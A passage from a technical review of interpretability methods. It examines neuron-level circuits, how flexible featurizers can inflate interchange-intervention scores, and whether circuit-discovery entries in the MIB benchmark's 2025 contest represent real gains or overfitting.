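Mueller and colleagues also describe their result as SAE features being no better than "neurons", by which they mean any single entries of a hidden vector. In most of the track's tasks, that vector is the running vector between layers. Other researchers usually reserve the word for the hidden units inside an MLP. An MLP computes many of these units, applies a non-linear function to each, and mixes the results to produce the output it adds to the running vector.

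In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that make Llama-3.1 8B choose a singular or plural verb. Circuits made of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the entries of MLP outputs. The researchers suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages the model's concepts to line up with individual units, while nothing comparable ties concepts to individual output entries. With an improved attribution method, about 200 hidden units gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and the hidden units matched SAE features in sparsity.

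MIB's raw dimensions are therefore probably a weak substitute for neurons in this sense. That makes it more striking that the SAEs failed to beat them, but it doesn't show how SAEs would compare with hidden units on the same variables.

Arora, Wu and colleagues also looked for the intermediate steps a model takes to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 of 257 influential neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, one of which seemed to represent Texas. Suppressing that group made the model name the capital of another state. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer when scaled up or down. This is weaker evidence than a successful interchange, because the researchers chose the scaling factor for each group and couldn't predict from suppressing "Texas" which capital should replace Austin. Copying in the group's values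 from a question about Oakland would test a specific prediction, that the answer changes to Sacramento.

Interest in neurons grew in late 2026. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If Cammarata is right, training an SAE to untangle those concepts is largely unnecessary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

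In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they report that steering models with neurons works about as well as trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

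However, a neuron with one clear meaning need not hold a whole causal variable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. The number of neurons needed also grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each word or word fragment to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also finds that principal components describe the image classifier AlexNet better than its neurons do, but principal components had no such advantage over raw dimensions in MIB.

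MIB's definition of a featurizer allows any hidden vector, so an entrant could train one mask on an MLP's hidden units and another on an SAE for the same MLP, then compare their IIA for variables such as a city's country or an answer's position. Both scores might be low, because swapping features in one MLP doesn't change what earlier layers have already written to the residual stream. But this would limit both masks equally, so the comparison would still be fair.

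## Expressiveness: when the mapping supplies the variable itself

The featurizer is a trained function, and a flexible enough one can compute the causal variable on its own. A high IIA, which is meant to show that the model represents the variable, can therefore come from the featurizer instead.

Suppose a model has memorised the answer to every two-digit addition. Its hidden vector only identifies the prompt, later layers look up the answer, and no part of the model computes a carry. A flexible featurizer can still convert the vector for 17 + 25 into two coordinates: an identifier for the prompt and the carry, which the featurizer works out from the identifier. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47 gives the combination "17 + 25, carry 0". No real prompt has this combination, because 17 + 25 has a carry of 1, so the inverse featurizer can map it to any unused vector. If training settles on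 one very close to the vector for 17 + 15, the model answers 32, as the causal model predicts, and the swap succeeds even though the model never uses a carry.

The rotation that DAS learns is much less flexible. It moves the base vector along a few fixed directions, by an amount that depends only on the two original vectors, so DAS can't set the result separately for each pair of prompts.

Researchers had a similar problem with probing classifiers, or probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a hidden vector. A powerful probe can memorise which words are nouns, so its accuracy may reveal little about the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested also training the probe on random labels to measure how much it could memorise. Others weighed a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues write in *The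 Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that nobody resolved this debate, and that it now applies to featurizers too. Interventions that use featurizers can have the same problem, though interventions had seemed to avoid it because a swap has to change the model's behaviour, while a probe only reads a vector. A featurizer's inverse writes to the model, so it can cause that change itself.

### Any algorithm fits any network

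Sutter and colleagues proved that, without limits on the featurizer, a perfect IIA is always possible. Their theorem covers any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different hidden vectors in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden vector that leads to it.
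- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

For any such pair, there are invertible maps, one for each layer, under which every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts. The proof constructs these maps layer by layer.

1. Map each hidden vector that occurs naturally to new coordinates, so that every single coordinate is enough to identify the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.
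2. Assign one coordinate to each variable of the algorithm. Since the coordinate identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.
3. Consider a swap, which puts a coordinate from the counterfactual among coordinates from the base. This mixture never occurs naturally, because its coordinates identify different inputs. It contains everything needed to calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap.
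4. Let the inverse map send the mixture to a hidden vector that makes the network give that answer. Infinitely many such vectors exist, so each mixture can have its own and the map stays invertible.

The spare neuron carries the information about earlier steps forward, so the same construction works in the next layer.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, provided its numbers have unlimited precision. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the construction can't work exactly as described. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a map. Finding one would require perfect knowledge of the network and every input, and Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

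Researchers face a problem called the non-linear representation dilemma. If a model stores a variable in a non-linear form, a linear featurizer may miss it. But if researchers allow every non-linear featurizer, they can no longer learn anything about the model from a featurizer's success.

### Random networks and rival algorithms

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training finds such maps. They compared three kinds of map: the network's own neurons, a linear map of the kind DAS uses, and a non-linear map built from a reversible neural network, whose size they could vary.

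The simplest task uses four short lists of numbers. The network should answer yes if the first two lists match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A small three-layer network learned this almost perfectly. For algorithms that check one or both pairs for equality as an intermediate step, the linear map's IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are harder to find there. But with the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers.

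When the test was repeated on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex map still reached an IIA of more than 80%. Guessing would give about 50%.

The non-linear map failed with a third algorithm, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step. IIA stayed near 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on its training data. They conclude that the map was probably too small for the function it had to learn. The featurizers that training can produce are therefore less powerful than the theorem allows.

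The indirect object identification test used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the causal variable was whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. Every test case involves a swap, so the map can write in the right answer each time.

Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA throughout training for the 410-million-parameter model. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the beginning. One- and two-layer maps reached that level later in training. The linear map approached it only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

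These maps were tested on new sentences, so they had not simply memorised the training sentences. But the names in the test sentences had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random network. On the trained network, it still scored 100%, and the linear map also did reasonably well.

New inputs therefore exposed the problem in a random network. A harder case is a trained network that solves the task with a different algorithm from the one under test. Sutter and colleagues built such networks using a law of logic. For any true or false values of *a*, *b* and *c*, "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)" has the same value as "*b* and (*a* or *c*)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store the first formula's steps in its second layer and another to store the second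 formula's steps there, then tested both algorithms on both networks.

| Formula the network was trained to use | Formula tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | the same | about 100% | about 100% |
| (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | *b* and (*a* or *c*) | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | the same | about 100% | 100% |
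| *b* and (*a* or *c*) | (*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*) | about 65% | 100% |

The linear map distinguished the algorithm in the network from its rival, while the non-linear map fitted both algorithms. The networks were tiny, but this experiment is the most relevant to a leaderboard because the right answer was known and the map with the higher IIA was worse at identifying it.

### The non-linear entry in the 2025 contest

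Both causal variable entries in the 2025 BlackboxNLP contest came from Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, who added non-linear functions to DAS. One entry passes the features through a small neural network during training. The other, called "orthogonal", applies only tanh, a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. The table gives the IIA that Arad and colleagues report, as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

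| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal (tanh only) | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer letter, Llama | 94 (100) | not entered | 95 (100) |
| Answer position, Llama | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
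| Answer position, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

The gains on RAVEL, the dataset about cities, are large. A swap with no effect would score about 50%, so the rise from 58% to 70% for the country attribute more than doubles the margin over that baseline. The gains on the multiple-choice questions are between 0 and 4 points and may be partly due to chance, because the test set has only fifty questions.

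Arad and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues, warn that such featurizers might find features that are not in the model, and say that "more controls are needed". The entry did not include a comparison with a random network, so its scores can't rule out this possibility.

Two details suggest that the warning may not explain the gains. First, the orthogonal variant did as well as the more powerful one on RAVEL, so the extra network did not cause the improvement there. Second, tanh by itself adds very little freedom. If it acts on each rotated coordinate separately and the inverse undoes it exactly, swapping the coordinates has the same effect with or without tanh, just as exchanging two temperatures gives the same result in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. DAS could then already have made the same final swap, and the gain would come from finding a better rotation during training. The same could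 be true of the other variant, since Arad and colleagues describe its network as active only during training.

If so, the entry is a better way to train a linear featurizer, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem is not a reason to distrust it. The DAS scores that Mueller and colleagues use as a ceiling would also be about 9 to 12 points too low on RAVEL. But if the inverse doesn't recover the original values exactly, the swap also distorts the vector, and the gain could have another cause.

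The carry result is weak evidence in the same direction. A featurizer that could supply any variable should have been able to supply the carry, which is easy to calculate from the two numbers, but the orthogonal variant did no better than DAS. The more powerful variant has no score for the carry, so the result doesn't rule out that this variant supplies the variable itself.

### Ways to limit the featurizer

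The simplest limit is to allow only linear featurizers. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there are grounds to believe the model stores the variable linearly.

How much a linear mapping misses depends on how often models store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. DAS can still swap a position on a circle by using two directions instead of one, because a circle lies in a plane. Some small recurrent networks are a clearer example of non-linear storage. They store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's size, so symbols in different places can share the same line. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained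 large language model stores non-linearly.

Some researchers are nevertheless developing non-linear alternatives. *Roots for Verbs*, a talk at Heidelberg University, presented a version of DAS that moves the base vector partway towards the counterfactual along a curve in hyperbolic space, instead of swapping coordinates.

A linear featurizer can also mislead. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests the map had learned part of the task. Earlier critics of DAS found that swapping a linear subspace can change the answer by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, though its developers dispute how serious this is.

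Researchers could instead allow non-linear featurizers and report their complexity along with their IIA. The Pythia results suggest that this would be informative, because simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. But there is no agreed way to weigh IIA against complexity. If a one-layer map scores 90% and a four-layer map scores 97%, nothing in the theory determines which is the better account of the model. A leaderboard could publish the whole curve of IIA against complexity, but ranking methods by a single number would require the same kind of arbitrary weighting that CPR and CMD apply to circuit size.

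*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes that a correct match between a network and an algorithm is already known, and examines which changes of representation would preserve it. An answer could show which featurizers are interchangeable, but not that the original match was genuine.

Geiger, who helped develop both DAS and MIB, joins Harding and Icard in defending causal abstraction without restricting the mapping. They compare the theorem to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if any mapping between physical and computational states is acceptable, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve causes and effects between the parts. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak to exclude unwanted cases.

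Geiger and colleagues accept that conclusion. In their view, a network does implement every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, because an experimenter can use the mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation also predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has observed. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. A child who really uses the three-step algorithm should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A mapping built only to fit the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

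This standard is sensible, and the experiment with new names supports it. The standard also makes the choice of test data crucial, since the same maps on the random network had passed the test with new sentences. MIB's private test set for indirect object identification does contain new names, but Hirlimann and colleagues did not enter that task. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the necessary mappings even with multi-layered reversible networks. This is less convincing, because it was true only of the algorithm that copies the first list. The mappings for the other algorithms were learnable.

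A comparison with random networks would be a more direct check, similar to comparing a circuit with random circuits. If a featurizer scores as well on a random copy of Llama as on the trained one, its score reflects the featurizer rather than what Llama has learned. MIB would need to change two rules to use this check. It discards every pair of prompts that the model answers incorrectly, which would leave a random network with almost no data. Entrants, who already upload a trained featurizer, would also have to train and upload one for the random copy.

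A featurizer could pass this check and still do the final calculation itself, because a trained network may hold the ingredients of a variable in a more convenient form than a random one. The organisers could base a stricter test on the networks trained on logical formulas. They would train models to use one of two algorithms, keep the choice secret, and ask entrants to submit featurizers for the variables of both. Each method's score would be how much higher its IIA was for the algorithm actually in the model than for the other. In Sutter and colleagues' two networks, the linear map would have scored about 25 and 35 points on this measure, and the non-linear map close to 0.

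## Generalisation: better methods or a better fit to the benchmark

Anyone entering MIB's circuit track can study its tasks, models and formulas in advance and design a method around them. A higher score can therefore come from a method that finds better circuits in general or from one that suits this benchmark in particular. The 2025 BlackboxNLP contest offers some evidence for distinguishing the two, because the three circuit teams explained how they built their entries and which score they hoped to improve.

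### Choosing edges more carefully

Most circuit methods give every edge an importance score and then choose which edges to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, took their importance scores from EAP-IG and changed only the second step. The usual greedy procedure starts at the model's output and works backwards, adding the highest-scoring edges that feed components already in the circuit.

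Their first change, bootstrapping, drops edges whose effect is uncertain. An edge can help the right answer on one sample of prompts and hurt it on another. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges with a measurable effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Nikankin and colleagues therefore resample the training data ten times, score every edge on each resample, and keep an edge only if an interval around its average score lies entirely on one side of a threshold:

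average ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √10

An edge with an average score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an interval from about 0.008 to 0.032, so the filter keeps it when the threshold is zero. This filter is more lenient than its nominal 95% confidence suggests. The spread of scores across resamples already measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of prompts, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. Without the division, the interval would run from −0.019 to 0.059 and the filter would remove the edge.

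The second change limits how many edges that work against the right answer can enter a circuit. For CMD, MIB ranks edges by the magnitude of their scores, which can let in too many edges with negative scores. Nikankin and colleagues reserve a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. If a circuit has ten edges and the share is 60%, the six with the highest positive scores go in first, followed by the four remaining edges with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign.

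Finally, they replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming. Each edge gets a variable that is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise. A solver then finds the combination with the highest total importance, subject to a limit on the number of edges and a rule that every included component must have both an input and an output. In early experiments, the solver reached much higher totals than the greedy search, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that EAP-IG's importance scores are inaccurate, in which case maximising their total brings little benefit.

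The team used the solver with the positive share for CMD and the solver with bootstrapping for CPR. Their validation results supported this choice. Adding bootstrapping to the greedy search improved CPR in all six model-task combinations they tried, but worsened CMD in four. For Qwen on indirect object identification, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62, while CMD worsened from 0.03 to 0.28. The contest results list both configurations under one name, so readers could easily assume that a single procedure produced both scores.

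### Combining methods and tracing whole paths

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, expected different methods to be biased towards different parts of a model, and hoped that combining them would give a more robust result. They entered three combinations:

- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. The team also tried taking the highest or the lowest of the scores, but the average worked best.
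- The sequential ensemble uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a learned-mask method, and trains the mask for 1,000 steps. The mask's weights lie between 0 and 1 and don't show whether an edge helps or hurts, so the team then had to restore the signs, either from the original scores or from the mask's gradients.
- The hybrid ensemble averages the three EAP scores and the sequential ensemble's score.

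The sequential ensemble's settings were chosen to minimise CMD − CPR on the validation data. CPR mostly determined the choice, even though the formula weights the two metrics equally, because good methods on these combinations differ by a few hundredths on CMD and often by several tenths on CPR.

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores whole paths from the model's input to its output. Ordinary edge patching changes everything downstream of an edge, so an edge's score mixes the effects of all the routes that continue from it. *IPE* passes the change along one route only. Suppose component B squares its input, which is normally 5, and 2 of that comes from component A. Removing A's part changes B's output from 25 to 9. The next component on the path receives that change of −16, and every component off the path keeps its normal input.

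A model has too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output, extends paths backwards one edge at a time, and drops any partial path whose effect falls below a threshold. This assumes that a longer path can't have a larger effect than the part already measured, which is false when effects cancel. If two routes into the same component have effects of +3 and −3, the part they share appears to have no effect, and the search drops both.

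MIB accepts rankings of edges or components but not of paths, so Brunello and colleagues had to convert their path scores by giving each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that contain it. An edge on ten paths that score 0.1 each therefore outranks an edge on a single path that scores 0.8, and the ranking no longer shows which edges work together. MIB's evaluation also influenced the choice of ablation. The team tried both deleting a path's contribution and replacing it with the counterfactual one, and expected replacement to score better because the evaluation uses counterfactual values. Replacement raised CPR from 0.72 to 2.24 for GPT-2 on indirect object identification.

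### The scores

Three combinations of model and task were compulsory. The table gives CPR followed by CMD on the private test set. The results for the entries come from Arad and colleagues, and those for the baseline come from Mondorf and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen, indirect object | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
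| Edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble has the best or tied-best CPR in every column. Its average is 1.83, compared with 1.59 for the baseline. On CMD, no entry clearly improves on the baseline.

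Arad and colleagues are more positive, describing all the entries as better than or comparable to even the strongest baselines. But the baseline scores in their tables match those Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test set, while the entries' scores are from the private test set. This matters most for the edge-selection entry, which has a higher CPR than the public baseline on both indirect object combinations but, against the private baseline, ties on three of the six scores and does worse on the other three.

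Even the private baseline in the last column is uncertain. Mueller and colleagues report a private CPR of 1.61 for EAP-IG-inputs there, rather than 1.15. If they are right, none of the entries beat the baseline.

### Fitting the test examples

A method can overfit to MIB's test examples, tasks, models or formulas. New test prompts can reveal only overfitting to the test examples, which is also the kind that machine learning researchers have studied most.

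In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed how a leaderboard can leak information about hidden data. A contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above average, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers move up the leaderboard although the contestant has learned nothing about the task. Blum and Hardt proposed publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. In practice the damage has often been smaller than this attack suggests. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder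 images, not to years of tuning on the same test set.

MIB's main safeguards are its private test set and the limit on submissions. The new names in the private indirect object prompts also help, but they don't test new phrasings, and Wu and colleagues found that a circuit can depend on the sentence template. Two members of the edge-selection team, Arad and Belinkov, also helped organise the contest. This weakens these safeguards in principle, but the entry's private scores give no sign of an advantage.

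The image benchmarks that Recht and colleagues studied had at least 10,000 test images, whereas MIB's multiple-choice task has 50 questions in each test set. The parallel and sequential ensembles both had a CPR of 0.99 for Qwen on the public questions, but the sequential ensemble was ahead by 0.37 on the private ones. The hybrid ensemble's lead of 0.04 over the baseline in that column could therefore easily be noise.

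Its lead on indirect object identification is more credible because it appears on both the public and private test sets, which have 1,000 prompts each, so luck with the test prompts is an unlikely explanation. The lead was 0.38 on the public set and 0.54 on the private set for GPT-2, and 0.20 and 0.15 for Qwen. However, Mondorf and colleagues warn that they could not exactly reproduce the public baseline.

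Most of the gains from edge selection are much smaller. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests on the public data, their method had a better CMD than the greedy search in four of six combinations, by 0.0004 to 0.0026. The greedy search's CMD changed by 0.004 to 0.044 from the validation data to the test data, and in each combination this change was larger than the gain. The comparison is rough, because the same chance variation partly affects two methods tested on the same prompts, but gains this small would need a significance test. One CPR gain stands out, for Qwen on indirect object identification, where CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51 while the greedy score differed by only 0.01 between the two datasets.

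The positive share also shows how tuning on a small dataset can mislead. Nikankin and colleagues chose it separately for each combination, but in four of the six, the solver got exactly the same validation score without it. It changed the score only for Gemma on indirect objects and on multiple choice, the two combinations where the method did worse than the greedy search on the test data. On multiple choice, the method improved CMD from 0.123 to 0.105 on the 50 validation questions but worsened it from 0.088 to 0.091 on the 50 test questions.

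Méloux and colleagues note that researchers rarely report circuits with estimates of uncertainty. None of the three contest papers gives confidence intervals for its scores.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. For EAP-IG with GPT-2 on indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues report a CPR of 1.85 on the public test set and Nikankin and colleagues report 2.49. That gap is larger than the hybrid ensemble's lead over the baseline, so researchers should compare a new method with a baseline they ran themselves using the same code.

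### Fitting the tasks, the models or the metric

Two of MIB's four tasks, the multiple-choice and science questions, are little studied, which should discourage methods that work only on familiar tasks. This protection weakened once MIB was published, because every entrant now has training and validation data for all four.

Mondorf and colleagues chose different settings for each of their three combinations, including the learning rates and, for GPT-2, a different way of restoring the signs. Such tuning is legitimate if users can do it too. But someone investigating a new behaviour would need a validation set and the computing power for a similar search, and the score doesn't show how well the method would work without that search.

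MIB guards against methods that suit a single model by including four models. This works only if teams enter results for all four, but four of the five entries in Arad and colleagues' results cover only GPT-2 and Qwen.

Whole-path scoring shows why the range of models matters. On the same task, its CPR was 2.24 for GPT-2 and 0.35 for Qwen, where a random ranking gets 0.28. Brunello and colleagues had used GPT-2 to set the threshold for abandoning paths. They think the search found too few edges in Qwen, which has more layers and so many more possible paths. A lower threshold or a larger search might help, they suggest. If so, the idea may still be sound, but the computation it needs would rise steeply with model size.

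Qwen may be harder than GPT-2 for several kinds of method, so the drop doesn't prove that the team overfitted to GPT-2. Plain EAP, which is older than MIB, fell from 1.20 on GPT-2 to 0.26 on Qwen, and exact patching of edges fell from 2.30 to 1.21. Testing on GPT-2 alone would miss this difference in difficulty.

The edge-selection entry failed elsewhere, on the multiple-choice task with Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP and 0.74 for a random ranking. The test used only fifty questions, but noise probably doesn't explain a gap this large. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, circuits with up to 10% of the edges can together add at most 0.15 to CMD, so the entry's faithfulness must also have been well below 1 at 20% or 50% of the edges. One possible cause is the bootstrapping filter, which raised CMD from 0.14 to 0.33 in the validation tests on Qwen's version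 of the task. This is a guess, because Nikankin and colleagues discuss only the three smaller models. The entry's CPR for Llama on this task was 1.22, above the baseline's 1.05, so the problem doesn't show up in that metric.

Using two scores should make either formula harder to exploit, but MIB lets entrants submit different circuits for each score. The edge-selection team openly did so, and Matryoshka Attribution later went much further in pursuing CPR. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the score.

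MIB also does not account for compute. Nikankin and colleagues say that their solver scales poorly with the number of edges and brings only modest gains. The hybrid ensemble needs three attribution methods plus 1,000 training steps, but is scored the same way as plain EAP. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare running times. Someone with a fixed compute budget might get a better circuit by running a method that needs less compute on more prompts.

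### Two later methods

Two papers from 2026 tested new ways of scoring edges. Arora, Wu and colleagues, who had studied circuits made of individual neurons, also tried a method called RelP on MIB. Like EAP, RelP multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient. It runs the model normally but simplifies the gradient by treating the attention pattern and other non-linear factors as constants.

Llama's MLPs need one further correction because they multiply two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, the value of *x*² at *x* = 3 is 9, but the gradient (6) times the input (3) is 18, twice the correct amount. RelP halves the gradient at such products so that the importance scores add up correctly. It needs one backward pass, while the researchers' version of integrated gradients used ten.

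In the RelP paper, RelP beat integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in almost every setting tested. The paper's MIB evaluation covered only Llama-3.1 8B and reported only CMD.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC (easy) | ARC (challenge) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
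| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP's average score on MIB is the same as plain EAP's, although Arora, Wu and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark. Its clearest win is on the harder science questions, while EAP does better on the easier ones. They also reported only the best of several RelP variants, which makes the result slightly optimistic if they chose that variant by its score on the same data. RelP's large advantage on subject-verb agreement was in circuits made of much smaller units, such as neurons, whereas MIB uses whole attention heads and MLPs. A method can therefore be a real advance for one kind of circuit and still get an ordinary score on this leaderboard.

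In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) score components and edges without gradients or patching. They pass each candidate answer, such as "Mary" and "John", through the model by itself and subtract one final vector from the other to get a direction that separates the two answers. They then run the original and counterfactual prompts and measure how far the change in each component's output points in that direction. To score edges, they work backwards from the important components and estimate how much of the relevant signal each earlier component supplied. The method uses only the last word of the prompt and ignores the rescaling between layers.

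Saurez and colleagues did not set out to beat existing methods, and their method has a worse CMD than EAP-IG-inputs in all eleven combinations they tested. Its CMD is better than plain EAP's in one combination, tied in three and worse in seven. Their CPR scores are not comparable with MIB's. They report a CPR of 0.97 for EAP-IG-inputs with GPT-2 on indirect object identification, about half of MIB's figure. In most of their results, CPR and CMD add up to about 1, which suggests that they computed both from the same circuits instead of ranking edges separately for each score.

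Their baselines are more useful for judging MIB, because they cover two models outside the benchmark (Llama-3.2 1B and OPT-1.3B) and a task outside its circuit track (subject-verb agreement). Eight of the eleven model-task combinations involve a new model, the new task or both. EAP-IG-inputs had a better CMD than plain EAP in six of these and tied in the other two. This suggests that their ranking holds beyond MIB, at least for models up to 1.3 billion parameters. On the larger Llama-3.1 8B, however, plain EAP has the better average.

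### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

EAP and EAP-IG are older than MIB, so nobody could have designed them to suit it. But no one appears to have directly tested whether improvements made for the leaderboard carry over to other settings. None of the three contest teams tested its method's gains on a task outside MIB, and Mondorf and colleagues say it is unclear how well their ensembles would work on other benchmarks or model architectures. All three teams released their code, so other researchers could run the hybrid ensemble on subject-verb agreement with its settings fixed and check whether it still beats EAP-IG-inputs.

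The indirect evidence is mixed. Matryoshka Attribution leads MIB by a wide margin, but it did about as well as JuntaLearner and exact patching when Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested it on fifteen other combinations, though they also used a different score. On Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, EAP-IG recovered far less of the model's accuracy than ACDC, an older and slower method.

A 2026 software library called CircuitKIT includes a test of transfer, but for circuits and not for methods. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as

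transfer = faithfulness on the new task / faithfulness on the original task

A circuit found on ordinary indirect object prompts might have a faithfulness of 0.9 on those prompts and 0.6 on prompts with a longer, two-sentence context, which gives a transfer score of 0.67. The ratio can mislead, since a poor circuit with a faithfulness of 0.3 on both tasks would score a perfect 1. Seth and colleagues report no results for this test. It would also measure whether a circuit transfers, which is different from whether the method generalises. A method generalises if it finds good circuits when run afresh on a new task, even if the circuits have nothing in common.

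Their experiments do include a test of that second kind, which ran EAP-IG without retuning on models from six families, using indirect object identification and a task about choosing a later year. When they patched everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values, faithfulness was at least 0.91 in all twelve combinations of model and task. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero instead, faithfulness ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. The high scores with counterfactual patching are less impressive than they look because the circuits kept about 70% of the model's components. For Gemma-2 2B on indirect objects, the circuit scored only 1.2 times as high as a random one of the same size.

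Seth and colleagues also tested whether faithful circuits are more useful for changing a model. They pruned Llama-3.2 3B Instruct using importance scores from each of ten methods, each time removing the 30% of attention heads and MLPs with the lowest scores. They then measured how much of its accuracy the model kept on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model kept 87% with scores from plain EAP but only 57% with scores from EAP-IG, not much more than the 52% it kept after random pruning. It kept 99% with scores from a circuit method called IBCircuit. Across the ten methods, those with higher faithfulness under patching tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78).

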